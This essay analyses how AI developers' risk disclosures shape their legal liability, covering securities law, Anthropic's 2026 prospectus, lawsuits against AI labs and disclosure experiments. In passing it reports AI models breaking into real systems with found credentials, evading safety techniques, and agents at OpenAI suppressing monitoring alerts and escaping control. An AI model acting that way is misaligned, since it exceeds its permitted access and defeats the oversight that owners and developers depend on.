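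Disclosing an unmeasured risk probably harms the defence less than developers might fear. If other researchers have published work on the same danger, the knowledge is already accessible and the developer gains nothing by staying silent. Disclosure hurts the defence more when only the developer has seen the warning signs, but a court will still learn about them if it orders the developer to hand over its evidence. A general statement that unknown failures may remain has little effect, since it neither identifies the defect nor shows that nobody could have found it. The developer would do better to publish a detailed account of which failures it looked for, which methods it used and what those methods could not detect.

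A specific warning can also expose the developer to claims. In 2005 the manufacturer of some pacemakers told doctors that a component might gradually degrade and recommended that they consider replacing the devices. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that if a group of such devices has a potential defect, a court may treat each one as defective without proof that it would have failed. The manufacturer could therefore be liable for the cost of replacing them. If courts extended this to AI, a developer that announced a dangerous flaw in a model might face claims from users whom the flaw had not yet harmed. The comparison is imperfect because a patient whose pacemaker may fail is in far greater danger than most chatbot users.

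### Warnings to investors

Warnings offer more protection under securities law, because an investor who reads about a danger can decline to buy the shares. In 1995, Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, such as revenue projections and management's plans. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, a company is not liable in a private lawsuit for such a statement if it identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make the results differ. Even without these warnings, the plaintiff has to prove that the executive who made or approved the statement knew it was false or misleading.

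Suppose the developer tells investors it plans to have the safeguard running by June and warns that hidden misalignment could delay it. If the safeguard is late, the warning should protect the developer. If the developer instead says the safeguard is already running on every platform when it is not, the safe harbour does not apply, because the statement is about the present.

The safe harbour does not cover initial public offerings or companies not yet subject to regular reporting duties. A company selling shares for the first time has to rely on an older doctrine, under which a statement that "bespeaks caution" might not count as misleading to investors. The law firm Venable's guide *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) calls the doctrine an important line of defence when the statutory protection is unavailable.

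Under section 11 of the Securities Act, a company is liable for material misstatements in the registration statement for a public offering, even if they were innocent. A rating such as "low risk" is arguably an opinion, and in *Omnicare* (2015) the US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong. An honest opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it reached the opinion and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. A developer that called its misalignment risk "low" without mentioning that its models often recognise when they are being tested could mislead investors in this way.

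### Risks that have already happened

In 2018 Google found a software bug that had exposed private data on Google+, its social network, for about three years. Justia's *Rhode Island v. Alphabet, Inc* (2021) recounts that Google and its parent company, Alphabet, concealed the discovery, published generic warnings about cybersecurity and told investors that their risk factors had not materially changed. Shareholders sued, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let part of the suit go ahead in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021). Cooley PubCo (2021) explains that the shareholders had plausibly alleged that the warnings were misleading, because Alphabet presented as hypothetical something that had already happened. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle the case.

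The same court followed that ruling in 2023 in *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.* (*In re Facebook*). Facebook's annual report for 2016 had described misuse of its users' data by other companies as a possibility. Shareholders alleged that Facebook already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. The court let their claims about those statements proceed. It upheld the dismissal of claims about two other warnings, on security breaches and on losing the public's trust, because the shareholders had not alleged that those risks had materialised by the time of the report. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

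Both rulings decided only that the lawsuits could continue, and some courts elsewhere in the country have been more sympathetic to companies. But several leading AI developers have their headquarters in San Francisco, which is in the Ninth Circuit. A developer takes a considerable risk if it writes only that a model "could" break into another company's systems after one has already done so.

The rulings should encourage companies to report incidents, but companies can also respond by adding more boilerplate. After *Alphabet*, a law firm advised companies in a note on Mondaq to consider a disclaimer that listing a risk does not imply it has yet to occur. Such a disclaimer may help in court, but it doesn't tell investors which of the listed risks have occurred.

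### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026 and amended it in November. The offering raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the filing's risk factors ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

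*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that Anthropic also warned that AI could advance beyond the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models. The statutory safe harbour did not apply to these warnings because they were made in connection with an initial public offering.

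The company described several dangers both as possibilities and as events, which is what the *Alphabet* ruling calls for.

| Danger | What Anthropic warned could happen | What it disclosed had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions by models | Systems act harmfully at scale without human intervention | Four of its models gained unauthorised access to real systems |
| Loss of oversight | Its ability to measure alignment declines | Models have become better at getting round some safety techniques |
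| Misuse | Greater harm, including in biology | Attackers have used AI in high-profile cyberattacks |

Mills describes one of the break-ins, in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and reached someone's personal information. An investor who read this could not plausibly complain later that Anthropic had presented such break-ins as hypothetical.

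Anthropic also told investors it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. That statement concerns the past, so the surrounding warnings protect it much less. If Anthropic's records turned out to contain such evidence, shareholders could argue that the statement was misleading. The company's search for incidents had already proved incomplete once, in August.

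The warnings therefore seem to protect the developer fairly well against claims by shareholders who lose money because a model causes a disaster. They do nothing for people who are harmed by the disaster but never bought shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, wants AI companies to produce a second prospectus on the risks to everyone else. Anthropic already publishes risk reports with a similar purpose, but securities law gives the public no claim if a report is wrong.

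A longer disclosure is not necessarily more candid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic also warned investors that speaking openly carries risks, since its position on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*.

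### The suits of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Their main evidence of danger is statements by the companies' leaders. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund and others, 2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, along with Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

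The plaintiffs also quote Anthropic's prospectus. In an amendment of 10 November, the company warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Two days later, the plaintiffs, who were not investors, used that warning in their lawsuit. They also use the companies' admissions about opacity to argue that developers can't protect the public from systems they do not understand.

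These warnings show that the companies' leaders take the danger seriously, but they concern AI in general and are weak evidence that any particular deployment is unlawful. The plaintiffs face another obstacle because California's Unfair Competition Law requires private parties who sue to have lost money or property through the practice they challenge. The state's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this test by showing it diverted resources to respond to the practice. By 13 November, no court had ruled on the suit and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

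California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a more specific case against OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable". It cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, and alleges that the company used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it ran such tests under strict control. The state still has to prove these allegations.

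Bonta also relies on disclosures OpenAI made after the attack, including its report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports it has published.

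California also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court accepts those figures, the reports OpenAI published would help prove what it knew, and its failure to disclose the rest would support the claim that it misled people. A developer in this position can't reduce its legal exposure much by disclosing only some of its incidents.

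The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the total would be $400,000. But in *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), California's Supreme Court counted one violation for each person to whom encyclopaedia salesmen had made false statements. If a million people had received a misleading assurance about safety, the same rule would allow penalties of up to $5 billion.

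Bonta also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community shares. Whether such a claim succeeds can depend on what the defendant knew. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld nuisance liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. A general warning that AI can assist cyberattacks would be modest evidence of knowledge, while a record that agents had already escaped from the same test environment would be far stronger. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed such signs in the weeks before the attack.

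### Whether disclosing makes people less careful

Disclosure could also change how a developer behaves. People who have admitted to a problem may feel freer to act badly afterwards, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. The best-known evidence comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore. They asked students to estimate the value of the coins in several jars. The students saw each jar briefly from a distance and received a suggestion from an adviser who could examine it more closely.

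Estimators earned more if they were accurate. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate, and others when their estimator guessed high. Half of the advisers who benefited from high guesses worked with estimators who knew about this conflict of interest.

| What advisers earned more for | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | $14.21 |
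| High estimates, conflict hidden | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High estimates, conflict disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by $4. The estimators became more sceptical, guessing $6.02 below the suggestion instead of $3.35, but their guesses still rose by $1.33. Moral licensing may explain the extra exaggeration. Advisers may also exaggerate to compensate when they expect a listener to discount their advice.

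Later experiments gave mixed results. In 2011 Cain and his co-authors found the effect again when people estimated house prices. In 2013 Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters published an experiment titled *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict of interest often avoided it if they would have to disclose it. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang reported in 2009 that disclosure worked better when those receiving the advice could punish dishonest advisers.

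These experiments tested disclosure of conflicts of interest, not of risk, and none involved an AI developer. A student who exaggerates the value of some coins also has much less to lose than a company. The results suggest that disclosure is most likely to backfire when the people disclosing cannot avoid the conflict and face no penalty. A regulator that accepted "we disclosed that the risk is unmeasured" as a complete defence would come close to creating those conditions.

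### The effect on candour

The law gives a developer different incentives for different disclosures.

| Disclosure | Protection it offers | How a claimant could use it |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown failures may remain" | Little, except as part of fuller warnings to investors | Weak evidence of knowledge |
| An instruction that avoids a known danger | Good against a user who ignored it, if no safer design was reasonable | Evidence that the developer knew of that danger |
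| A full account of an incident | Good against investors | Strong evidence of notice if it happens again |
| "Our filters run on every platform" | None if it is false | Evidence that the developer misled people |
| "We estimate p at 0.009", without buying the safeguard | Good against investors | Strong evidence of negligence |

The vague statement in the first row is the safest to publish but the least useful to readers. The last row is the most useful and the most dangerous to publish, because the developer's own estimate of p is high enough that the safeguard was worth buying. A developer can avoid that danger honestly by buying the safeguard, but it can also avoid it by estimating p at 0.007 or declining to give a number.

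Suppose the developer believes p is 0.005 and deploys without the safeguard. If the £10 billion harm occurs, the developer expects a 30% chance of having to pay for it, or 50% if it has published a frank account of the danger. Publishing the account raises its expected liability by 0.005 × 0.2 × £10 billion, or £10 million. California's maximum penalty for failing to publish a required document is $1 million per violation, much too small to offset that increase. The risk of a shareholder suit might offset it, since a 4% chance of a settlement as large as Alphabet's has an expected cost of $14 million, roughly the same amount. Developers with publicly traded shares may therefore have more reason to disclose incidents than private ones.

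Insurers could give developers some incentive to disclose risks by charging less to those who do, but several have instead asked to exclude AI from their policies.

American law already protects some kinds of candour. Plaintiffs generally can't use a company's repair of a product after an accident to prove that it was negligent, because allowing this would discourage repairs. Most courts don't extend this protection to the company's own investigation of the accident. The protections are broader in aviation, where Congress bars plaintiffs in damages suits from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence, although they can still use the underlying facts. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a NASA programme can usually avoid a penalty.

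A similar law for AI could stop claimants from quoting a developer's probability estimates but still let them use its logs, test results and incident records. The developer could then publish an honest estimate of p without increasing its expected liability. This would disadvantage claimants in states where they have to prove that a safeguard was worth buying, because the developer's estimate might be the only one available.
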